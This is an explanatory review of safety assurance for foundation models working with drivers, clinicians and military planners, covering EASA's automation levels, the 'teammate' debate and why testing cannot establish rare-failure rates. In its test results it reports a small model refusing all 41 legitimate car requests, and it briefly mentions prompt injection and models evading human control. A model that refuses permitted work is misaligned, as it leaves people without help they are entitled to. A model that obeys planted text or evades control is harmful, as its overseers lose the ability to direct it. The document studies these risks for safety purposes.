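# Safety assurance for foundation models in human-autonomy teams: transport, medicine and defence

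## Foundation models, human-autonomy teams and safety assurance

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries have produced it for decades, mostly for systems with a specified function and a trained operator. Transport, medicine and defence now use AI models that accept almost any request in ordinary language and advise or act for drivers, clinicians and military planners. No such model has a full specification, and the person working with it often cannot see how it reached an answer.

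### Terms

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, use the term "general-purpose models". The most important part of their definition for safety is that the developer creates such a model without explicitly considering the final system that will contain it. For example, researchers have tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kenyan clinics and for car door locks, though OpenAI built it for neither. The developer of the general model works "upstream", and whoever builds it into a product and deploys it works "downstream".

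A human-autonomy team consists of people and an AI system that divide and coordinate tasks towards a goal. Aviation regulators call this "human-AI teaming". Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, distinguish autonomy from ordinary automation, which follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance. An autonomous system can, to varying degrees, adapt and choose among actions. In the military teams they describe, people keep the overall mission and the high-level decisions, and the autonomous systems carry out assigned tasks. Other teams divide authority differently, and the AI system's authority can range from offering a suggestion to acting on its own.

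A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Unlocked doors are a hazard in a car at highway speed because a child might open one, but they are usually harmless in a parked car. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Car engineers also rate controllability, which is roughly whether the driver or someone nearby can still prevent the harm, so their analysis includes a judgement about human performance from its first step. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies this kind of hazard analysis to SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and user instructions. It considers what follows if a function goes wrong in situations such as overtaking or reversing, rates how severe, likely and controllable the result is, and sets a safety goal for each top-priority hazard.

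The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work, such as certain roads and speeds or certain clinics and patients. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli and colleagues take their definition from a UK defence standard and trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements.

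### Testing, assurance and certification

*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs decide whether a car should carry out a spoken request. Each of its 202 scenarios gives the model a transcribed command, the speaker's role, whether the car has authenticated the speaker, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. The model must pick one of seven responses: execute the command, refuse it, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the driver to do it by hand, trigger an emergency response, or do nothing because the car has no such function. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave the reference answer in 180 scenarios (89.1%). It executed the command in 3 of the 161 scenarios that called for a different response.

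These results come from a model test, which measures how often errors occur on a fixed set of cases, and a good score can mislead. When Afroze and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, only generic safety guidance, it never wrongly executed a command, but it also refused all 41 requests that it should have carried out. Even a perfect score from a more capable model would not rule out errors, because zero errors in 161 randomly drawn cases would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%. The researchers also composed these cases themselves rather than drawing them at random, and they assumed that the car had transcribed the command correctly and knew who was speaking.

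Assurance has to deal with all of that for the whole car. The carmaker might argue that a wrong decision by the model cannot unlock a door at speed, because a separate and much simpler program reads the speed and blocks the command. It then has to show that the speed reading is reliable, that the block works, and that no other route to the locks exists. The model's error rate becomes one piece of evidence among several, and perhaps not the most important. Afroze and colleagues similarly hold that no model they tested is suitable as the only safeguard, and they call for an independent layer that checks permissions and vehicle state before any function runs.

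An authority would certify the car if it examined the car and found that it met the authority's requirements. That decision could be correct and still leave a hazard unaddressed if none of the requirements covered spoken commands. The carmaker could also have a strong safety argument without having a certificate.

Assurance is also "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all", according to *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops. An assurance argument holds only under the conditions and assumptions that went into it, so someone has to go through it again if the carmaker switches to a newer model or lets back-seat passengers give commands.

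### Three assistants

A voice assistant that turns a driver's words into vehicle commands leaves the least room for a human check. Afroze and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have built ChatGPT-based features into their assistants, and *DriveSafe* (2026) adds BMW, Tesla and Renault to the carmakers that have introduced or announced similar features. In the arrangement that Afroze and colleagues tested, the model decides whether the car should act on the driver's request, and nobody reviews that decision unless the assistant asks for confirmation. The driver is watching the road and has a few seconds at most to check it. Many errors, such as needlessly refusing to change the temperature, would only annoy the driver. Others could injure people, such as unlocking the doors at speed or switching off lane assistance on a highway, which the reference answers leave the driver to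 do by hand. The models did worse on these manual-control scenarios than on most other types. GPT-4o was right in 13 of the 20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 16.

When a clinical assistant proposes a diagnosis to a physician, there is more time and a qualified person makes the decision. The best-documented example is AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o and used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health. Its users are mostly clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and may diagnose and prescribe on their own. The model receives the visit notes and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician may follow or ignore. One user, Njeri, credits the tool with the referral of a child whose diagnosis a specialist then confirmed, and says the child would otherwise "have just gone home" (Michigan Public, 2026). Bad advice from the tool can lead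 to a wrong drug or a missed disease, and the error may not show for days.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from the tool's use in 2024. The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the model's responses (99%) agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines, but they also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. The two ratings measure different things. Because only 14 responses fell short on guidelines, at least 101 of the 115 with potentially harmful recommendations were judged to agree fully or mostly with them. Clinicians adopted the potentially harmful advice wholly or partly in 67 of the 115 cases, though follow-up found no patient harmed by it. The reviewers also had safety concerns about the clinicians' own unaided first notes in 547 records, and the tool helped to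 reduce the risk in 118.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial of a later version, which ran automatically as the clinician typed. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and in that time the clinician had to examine the patient, write the notes and, with the tool, weigh the model's advice. The researchers note that the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

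A planning assistant proposes courses of action to military staff, who choose among them or rework them before a commander decides. The US Air Force tried out such tools in a simulated combat exercise in 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, and that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best machines with typical human work, and Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the 97% came from a single vendor that had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand in a two-week sprint. One participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", which planners still had to finish. Henley says the organisers watched for the risk that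 language models would invent things, but does not identify the technology behind each tool.

An error in such a plan can send a crew out without enough fuel or into air defences missing from the plan. Staff can partly choose how much time they have to catch it. If they receive a plan in one minute and spend the next eighteen checking it, they are no slower than before, but they lose the speed they wanted from the tool.

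### The problem and its present scale

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Cranfield University and the Swedish manufacturer Saab, describes the problem that the three assistants have in common. Kong and colleagues observe that foundation models are entering safety-critical teams in transport, medicine and defence. These models are deep neural networks, often called "black boxes" because users cannot inspect their reasoning directly. Members of a team have to understand one another, so Kong and colleagues argue that people need to convey their intentions to the machine, that the machine needs to explain its actions to them, and that the team's common goal is at risk if either is missing. They propose an explainable interface, the part of a system that presents explanations to the user and takes the user's state and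 feedback into account.

This argument relies heavily on trust, but more trust is not always better. Kong and colleagues list over-trust and complacency among the known effects of working with automation. Safety requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians in the Kenyan studies made both kinds of error. In the 67 cases above, they adopted advice they should have rejected. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and found the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, yet clinicians followed it in full in only 195 and ignored it in 232. An interface that simply raised trust would have helped with the alerts but made the harmful advice more dangerous.

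Deployment of foundation models has grown considerably since 2024. In transport, Google began putting its Gemini model into cars that run Android Automotive, a built-in operating system, in June 2026, according to Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). Leong (2026) reported in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* that by October Google was also expanding Gemini's help for drivers in Android Auto. In medicine, monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 13.9% of queries concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

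In defence, the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to its whole workforce in December 2025, at first with a version of Gemini and later with ChatGPT and Grok too (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds" (Department of War, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). The department stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but this leaves open whether commanders can judge the options as fast as they arrive.

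The safety of such teams rests on three assumptions. The first is that somebody can assure the model, or at least the system around it, well enough for its stated use. The second is that a person will catch the remaining errors. Habli and colleagues observe that human oversight has so far been treated as a central safeguard in the partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving. The third is that explanations help this person tell good output from bad. These assumptions depend on one another. For example, a carmaker that cannot show that its model will never authorise a dangerous command is likely to fall back on asking the driver to confirm commands, and a driver who does not understand why confirmation is needed may just give it.

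## When an AI system counts as a team member

Writers on AI sometimes call any pairing of a person with a machine a team. The label matters for safety because it affects which one has to monitor the other and what a designer may expect the person to do when something goes wrong.

### Tools, supervision and teaming

A person who uses a tool decides what to do, and the tool does only that. A supervised machine has more autonomy because it runs on its own between interventions, as an autopilot does when it holds a set altitude. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes supervision in five steps, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: the supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The supervisor can change the machine's goal, but the division of work between them stays the same.

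Tsamados and his co-authors reserve "teaming" for arrangements in which tasks and roles shift during the work in response to what each party does. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a mainly NASA paper on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) also require interdependence, meaning that each party's work must depend on the other's or at least benefit from it. In their view, a teammate needs enough autonomy to survey its surroundings, make decisions and learn from the results, and current systems don't have that much. The looser sense of "team" also includes arrangements in which a designer has fixed the division of tasks beforehand.

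### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turned these distinctions into a set of levels in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The level depends on what the system contributes to a task and how much authority the end user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | Example |
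|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorting incoming information or predicting a value |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
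| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override | Limited, after an alert | Flying a fleet of drones while an operator stands by to end a flight |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | None given |

In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal. It follows a predefined division of tasks and reports what it does, but the user and the system need not share a picture of the situation. In collaboration, they pursue a common goal, share a picture of the situation and reallocate tasks in real time, so they have to communicate well. EASA concedes that a machine has only a "situation representation" and says it uses the term shared "situation awareness" for ease of reading. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

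The 2024 paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3 in a draft third issue, released for comment in June. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary, the draft applies "human-AI teaming" to Level 2B alone, which would bring EASA close to the strict definition that Tsamados et al. use. None of this is binding yet. In September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal for rules based on Levels 1 and 2, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

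The levels also apply to systems outside aviation, though only by analogy. The Kenyan clinical tool AI Consult and the US Air Force's planning tools would be at Level 1B, because they make proposals and people decide. A voice assistant that opens a car window on request is closer to Level 2A. None reaches Level 2B, so none is a teammate in the strict sense.

### Who may do what, and who does it now

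EASA has separate terms for two meanings of "division of tasks". The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the user or the system may receive, and the allocation pattern is the set that the system has at a given moment.

In EASA's example of collaboration, a pilot and a system share the goal of managing the flight profile during a descent. The system is responsible for speed and operates the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and does not touch the throttle. A task can pass from one to the other, but only one can hold it at a time.

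In a second example, the pattern can change while the scheme stays fixed. An aircraft system that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, the horizontal control surfaces, the autopilot and the thrust. In the cruise it may only monitor and adjust speed to maintain altitude. During the initial climb it may also control flaps, ailerons and attitude. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the designers also set the pattern in advance, whereas at 2B the pilot and system can change it during the flight. At 2B, a pilot busy with a radio call could therefore hand over the trim, if the scheme includes it.

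The fixed scheme helps a safety engineer by limiting the actions whose failure they have to consider, even if nobody can foresee every order in which the pilot and system will swap those actions.

### Four conditions for joint work

To collaborate, a machine has to do some of what people do in good teams. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four conditions for collaboration: the parties have to agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. Today's language models have removed some of the obstacles the paper lists.

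The agreement, which Klein and his co-authors call the Basic Compact, is often tacit. It commits each party to put the common goal before its own short-term ones, to repair misunderstandings and to give a signal before dropping out. A driver who switches on the emergency blinkers, for example, warns others that the usual expectations no longer hold. A foundation model can state that it accepts a goal, ask what the user meant and correct a misunderstanding. It is harder for the model to signal that it cannot do its part, because it would first have to recognise this. Tsamados and colleagues count these models' poor recognition of their own limits among the main obstacles to controlling them. If a model writes a fluent flight plan from incomplete data, the crew gets no warning that the model is no longer doing its part.

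Predictability is the hardest condition for foundation models to meet. Members of skilled human teams learn to predict each other through long experience together, and organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures instead. Klein and colleagues observe that an agent may become less predictable as it becomes more adaptable. A foundation model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and its provider may update it, so what a crew learned about the old version may not hold for the new one. Procedures can also help make a model more predictable. In the car tests by Afroze and colleagues, the model had to choose one of seven responses, so a designer could know all the possible responses in advance, though not which one the model would choose.

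Directability looks easier, since anyone can instruct a language model in ordinary words. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs it with observability: users need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. An instruction in words works only if the model follows it. Models are also open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the input that the model treats as a command. Klein and his co-authors describe a more robust method, in which people set policies that limit an agent's behaviour without requiring its cooperation, such as a speed-based block on a car's door locks.

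Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties to a conversation share and can rely on. Klein and his colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to ask. The display made the event visible to everyone, but the commander also needed to know that the staff member had seen it.

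The same problem arises in a clinic. A tool such as AI Consult works from the notes the clinician has typed, while the clinician has also seen the patient. The clinician may not realise what information the tool lacks, and the tool may not detect what the clinician has missed. Tsamados and his co-authors consider shared understanding the hardest requirement for foundation models, which they describe as uninterpretable, unpredictable and lacking in reasoning and planning. Their criticism of the models' reasoning dates from 2024 and no longer applies to the leading models. The other two problems remain, and better reasoning cannot replace patient information missing from the notes.

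Klein and his co-authors expected that machines might one day join a team as a novice or a young child does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Current models handle language far better than that. But, as with a novice, a sensible team would not leave a model alone with a task if nobody else would notice it failing.

### Cases that strain the levels

If pilots accept every diversion airport that a Level 1B system proposes, the system in effect chooses the airport, even though the pilots formally have full authority. The 2024 concept paper has no rule that would move such a system to a higher level, because EASA assigns the level by what the system does, not by how users behave. Applicants in doubt should assume the higher level, but that helps little here because Level 2 is for systems that carry out actions, and this one only gives advice.

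EASA came closer to the problem in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, which bases the qualification of aviation organisations' AI tools on whether people rely on their output (EASA, 2026). A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. The same test would suit the adviser, and would treat one whom nobody checks as a source of decisions, whatever its level.

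People may accept most of a tool's advice because it is good, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that nobody is checking. Cases where the advice was bad are more informative. The Kenyan clinicians adopted much of the tool's potentially harmful advice, but they also did not act on many of its sound alerts, so they had not just let the tool decide for them. Level 1B would cover both kinds of behaviour.

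A conversation can also move from one level to another. A pilot might ask an assistant for the weather at three airports, then ask which of them is best, and then tell it to enter the new route. Those requests belong to Levels 1A, 1B and 2A respectively. To avoid reclassifying the assistant with every sentence, EASA makes the level static and requires the builder to classify the whole system by the highest level it can reach. This settles which requirements apply, but it does not alert the pilot when information turns into advice, which can take only a few words, as in the step from "this airport is within range" to "this airport is your best option". A builder can rule out Level 2 by not connecting the model to any aircraft function. No comparably simple measure would hold a conversational model to Level 1A, because it gives both information and recommendations as text.

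Researchers have argued for years about whether such scales are useful. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), critics object that scales of automation assume a fixed division of functions and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley defend the scales, arguing that they show different ways to share control of a given function and let researchers study how automation affects workload and performance. The criticism applies less to EASA's scale than to most, because EASA's sets requirements for a product rather than describing each moment of its use. For the same reason, a crew cannot use it to tell whether a person or the system is deciding at a given moment.

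Level 2 is also difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because it presupposes a fixed allocation scheme and nobody can list everything a foundation model might do. But the builder can list what the product allows the model to do. If software connects the model only to the throttle and airbrakes, it can operate only those controls, no matter what else it can discuss.

This answer works for actions but not for advice. A pilot who cannot have the model lower the landing gear can still ask it when to lower the gear and follow its suggestion, so the model could influence every task on the flight deck through the pilot. To prevent this, the builder would have to restrict what the model talks about and show that the restriction holds, which is much harder than leaving out a connection to the aircraft's controls. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft third issue allows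 language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. The draft also covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts, so whoever builds a general model into an aircraft would have to make it specific.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers would not call any AI system a team member. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on human-computer interaction and a prominent critic of the label, prefers to treat AI systems as tools under human control. One reason to avoid the label is that some decisions need a morally accountable party, and an AI system cannot be one. Tsamados and colleagues accept this, although they favour teaming. They also cite research in which people's sense of agency fell as automation increased, and in which losing that sense disrupted how people attributed moral responsibility. Calling an AI system a team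 member might make this worse by suggesting shared responsibility, although the research examined automation and loss of control rather than the effect of a label.

People may also be too quick to call an AI system a team member. Neogi and colleagues note that people tend to cooperate socially with a machine that appears to act independently, adapt and learn. A chatbot can give that impression through conversation alone, before anyone has established that it is predictable or will report its own failures.

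In EASA's shared descent, the system controls the throttle and the pilot normally leaves it alone, yet the pilot remains accountable for the operation. Neogi and her co-authors call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party may perform an activity while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the extra task of monitoring the other. They add that US airworthiness rules on flight-deck equipment implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of the pilots responsible for its safety. A system that collaborates with the pilots does not fit that assumption well.

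The stronger argument for human-machine teaming is that supervision already works badly. This argument does not require the machine to be an equal or able to share the blame. Tsamados and his co-authors cite the US Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces and whose operators commonly lost track of the air picture. They also cite the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris, whose crew could not work out what had gone wrong. Foundation models process information at a speed and scale that no supervisor can follow. They therefore contrast "negative control", in which a person steps in only after something goes wrong, with "positive control", in which the person shapes the work throughout. For example, military planners who build a plan step by step with an AI tool may notice a missing air-defence site sooner than planners who receive a finished plan.

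Neogi and her co-authors give some support for keeping people active. They note that a much-cited early report on dividing work between people and machines called humans poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. They also cite figures on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure to follow. A crew that had only watched a screen might have been less able to improvise, though the figures do not measure this.

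Direct evidence for teaming is thin. Tsamados and his co-authors cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, mostly run in laboratories with simulations or computer games. They call the value of teaming for human control a hypothesis, and expect that supervision could again become the main approach if developers moved to more predictable kinds of AI. They criticise supervision more convincingly than they show that a team keeps better control.

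Supporters and critics of calling an AI system a team member could agree on more than the term suggests. A pilot and a system can pass tasks back and forth without passing responsibility, which is one reason EASA keeps the end user accountable throughout Levels 1 and 2. Holding the pilot accountable is fair only if the pilot can follow what the system is doing and has time to override it.

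## Why the usual safety argument does not fit a foundation model

The usual safety argument for safety-critical software depends mainly on engineers understanding how the software works, with tests as supporting evidence. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers first look for hazards and change the design to remove or reduce them. They then write requirements for what the system must do in its environment, turn these into specifications for its parts, and write the code. To complete the argument, they must show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the code meets the specifications, and that any code not derived from a requirement causes no unacceptable harm.

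The usual safety argument has six premises: engineers have specified the function, inputs stay within known bounds, development is traceable, the same input produces the same behaviour, the version in service is the approved one, and the tests represent real use. A foundation model weakens all six, and deployers have at best a partial remedy for each.

### Specified function and bounded inputs

A conventional door-lock controller reads a few signals, such as the car's speed, the lock button and the key, so its engineers can list the combinations and state the correct output for each. A voice assistant has to handle any sentence a passenger might say, including "let the dog out" on a motorway, and nobody can write down the correct response to each one in advance.

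The check on unrequired code is even harder. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer who installs a whole software library to get a few trigonometric functions. A carmaker that installs a foundation model to operate windows and heating also gets the model's abilities to write poems and give medical advice, and cannot remove them or examine them separately.

These models also hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state things that are false. Engineers often look for hazards by working through a list of possible faults, asking what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the list may need phrases such as "is a lie". Adding such phrases helps engineers foresee the hazard but doesn't give them a way to rule it out.

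One repair is to narrow the task. Afroze and colleagues tested this by giving the small model Llama 3.2 3B the same seven permitted responses with different amounts of guidance. With only the list of responses, it gave the reference answer in 29.2% of scenarios and refused 37 of the 41 requests it should have carried out. Adding detailed rules for choosing among the responses raised its score to 40.1% and cut the wrong refusals to 17. However, the commands it wrongly executed rose from 3 to 6 of 161 as it became more willing to act. Narrowing the task limits what the model can do wrong but does not make its choices correct, and the limit still has to be enforced. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much stronger model, broke the required output format in 8.9% of its responses, though the researchers could still recover its decision each time.

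Another fix is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of approved documents and gives them to the model with the question. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes tests of two assistants, one supplied by BMW, that answer questions from car manuals. Retrieval makes some invented answers less likely, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that it moves the risk rather than removing it. The software may fetch the wrong page, or the model may misread the right one or leave out a warning. They add that a cited document can lend authority to a conclusion it does not support. A driver who sees a page number may be less likely to check the answer.

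### Traceable development, upstream and downstream

A carmaker that commissions a machine-learning component for one purpose, such as recognising road signs, can ask for records of every step from data collection to testing. It can then argue that the training images covered snow and darkness because the car will drive in both. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) explains why this argument fails for a large language model. The model's developer trained it on text from across the web to predict the next word or word fragment, and did not choose the data to meet a requirement about cars. If the model is closed, the carmaker also cannot see the data or the model's internals.

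McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that model developers and safety engineers also mean different things by safety. Developers, working upstream, typically study whether a model could evade human control or tell someone how to make a bomb. Safety engineers, working downstream, study whether a system is safe in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Good upstream results are little evidence that the car is safe, because a model that refuses every question about bombs may still unlock a door while the car is moving at speed.

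The deployer is therefore responsible for a model whose data and training it neither controls nor sees. It can choose a model, give it written instructions, test it, monitor it and sometimes train it further. Further training has risks, though, and Feakins and colleagues cite research in which training on apparently harmless data changed a model in unintended ways. An open model, whose internals anyone can download, gives the deployer more access but still provides no link between the training data and the requirements.

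Safety engineers have dealt with components of unknown origin before. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 has an advisory annex on judging pre-developed software by its record of failure-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach to older methods for off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree", in which engineers trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts they understand. Such methods suit a door lock, because a speed reading is enough to show that a command is dangerous, but they suit a clinical assistant such as AI Consult much less well, because no comparably simple reading shows that a diagnosis is wrong.

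*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) examines which methods from upstream research could serve companies that build closed models into safety-critical products. Evidence from the model's developer would be useful, for example on how often the model refuses harmless requests. The deployer would still have to show that the evidence applies to its own product, with its own instructions, microphones and users.

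### Repeatable behaviour and a fixed version

When software behaves the same way each time, engineers can reproduce a failure, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. Language models make this difficult because they usually pick each word partly at random. Developers can turn this randomness down. Afroze and colleagues did so for all five of their models, but they say only that the setting reduces variation.

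A model's results can vary widely between attempts when a task takes several steps. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had models deal with simulated customers and introduced a score that counts a task only if the model completes it on every attempt. GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks overall, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Current models are much stronger, but test designers still measure this consistency. According to *Policy as Code* (2026), CAR-bench, a newer test of in-car assistants with 58 software tools and 19 policies to obey, gives credit for a task only if the assistant passes all three attempts. A single attempt can also mislead a buyer who compares models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that tests with one run per question changed the ranking of four models 29.3% of the time.

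Repeated runs measure the variation in a model's output but do not remove it. Removing it would not be enough to make the model safe, because the model could still misunderstand "turn off lane assist" in the same way every time.

Vendors also replace their models. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Thomas (2020) pointed out that reliability testing has to start again after a software change unless engineers can show that the change cannot affect reliability. With conventional software, they can sometimes show this by tracing which parts the change touches. But an update to a foundation model may alter any part of its behaviour, and the deployer cannot see what the vendor changed.

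A deployer can reduce this problem by pinning the version, which means staying on one fixed release. This works only as long as the vendor keeps that release available, unless the deployer holds its own copy. Kasneci and Kasneci note that an assistant's behaviour can also drift while the model stays the same, because a persistent memory can carry bad information from one session into later ones.

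When the deployer does accept an update, checking only that it is about as good as the last version is not enough. *TAME* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, shows that this test limits the loss from each update but not the total loss over a series. Ten updates could each pass with a loss of one percentage point and together lose ten points. Comparing each version with the one originally approved would prevent this. The experiments in *TAME* were too short to show such losses building up, so the argument for this point is mathematical. The paper also warns that an update could remove one of several safeguards against the same failure without changing any score, because the remaining safeguards would still catch the test cases.

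### Tests that represent use

A test score predicts failures in service only if the test cases resemble the inputs users will give. Reliability engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over those inputs. Benchmarks seldom have one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmark designers mainly want to compare and rank models on a fixed set of questions.

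The car benchmark by Afroze and colleagues shows how much an overall score depends on the mix of scenarios tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in 97.6% of the scenarios where it should have carried out the command and in 80% of those where it should have left the driver to act manually. Its overall score was 89.1%, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. If 95% of real commands were ordinary and 5% called for manual control, the same accuracies would give an overall score of 96.7%. The score would be higher, but the model would be just as likely to make a dangerous error when a command called for manual control. Afroze and colleagues therefore warn against treating their error rates as the probability of an incident on the road.

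Benchmarks can also leak into training data. Developers train new models on data that increasingly resembles the published tests, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that this inflates scores. Without access to the training data, a deployer cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen similar questions.

The best available fix is to test the whole product on new cases from its intended setting. For a voice assistant, that means real speech in a noisy car, with the actual microphones, tools and safeguards. This would reveal failures that testing the model alone cannot, such as a transcription error that turns a harmless request into a dangerous one. The test would still need enough cases to provide any evidence about rare events.

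### How many failure-free hours

If a system fails independently with probability ε on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When n trials produce no failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every ε for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on ε of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this calculation to a rule that lets an AI agent act unattended after people have approved its actions ten times without a problem. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The 3/n shortcut, which is accurate only for larger n, would give 30%. The paper also shows that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

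The same reasoning works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target for self-driving cars of at most one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the present US rate. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is roughly 3 in 100 million per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a failure. One car would need around 3,400 years, and 10,000 cars driving for an hour a day would need about eight. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this target does not account for the public's likely reaction, and find it plausible that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They settle on a required rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same as for catastrophic failures in commercial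 aircraft, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to support.

Conventional software has the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* used similar arithmetic to argue that testing alone could not establish such rates. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies tested at once would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Aviation still meets its target because engineers also examine the design and can give reasons to expect few or no faults. Engineers largely lack such reasons for a foundation model.

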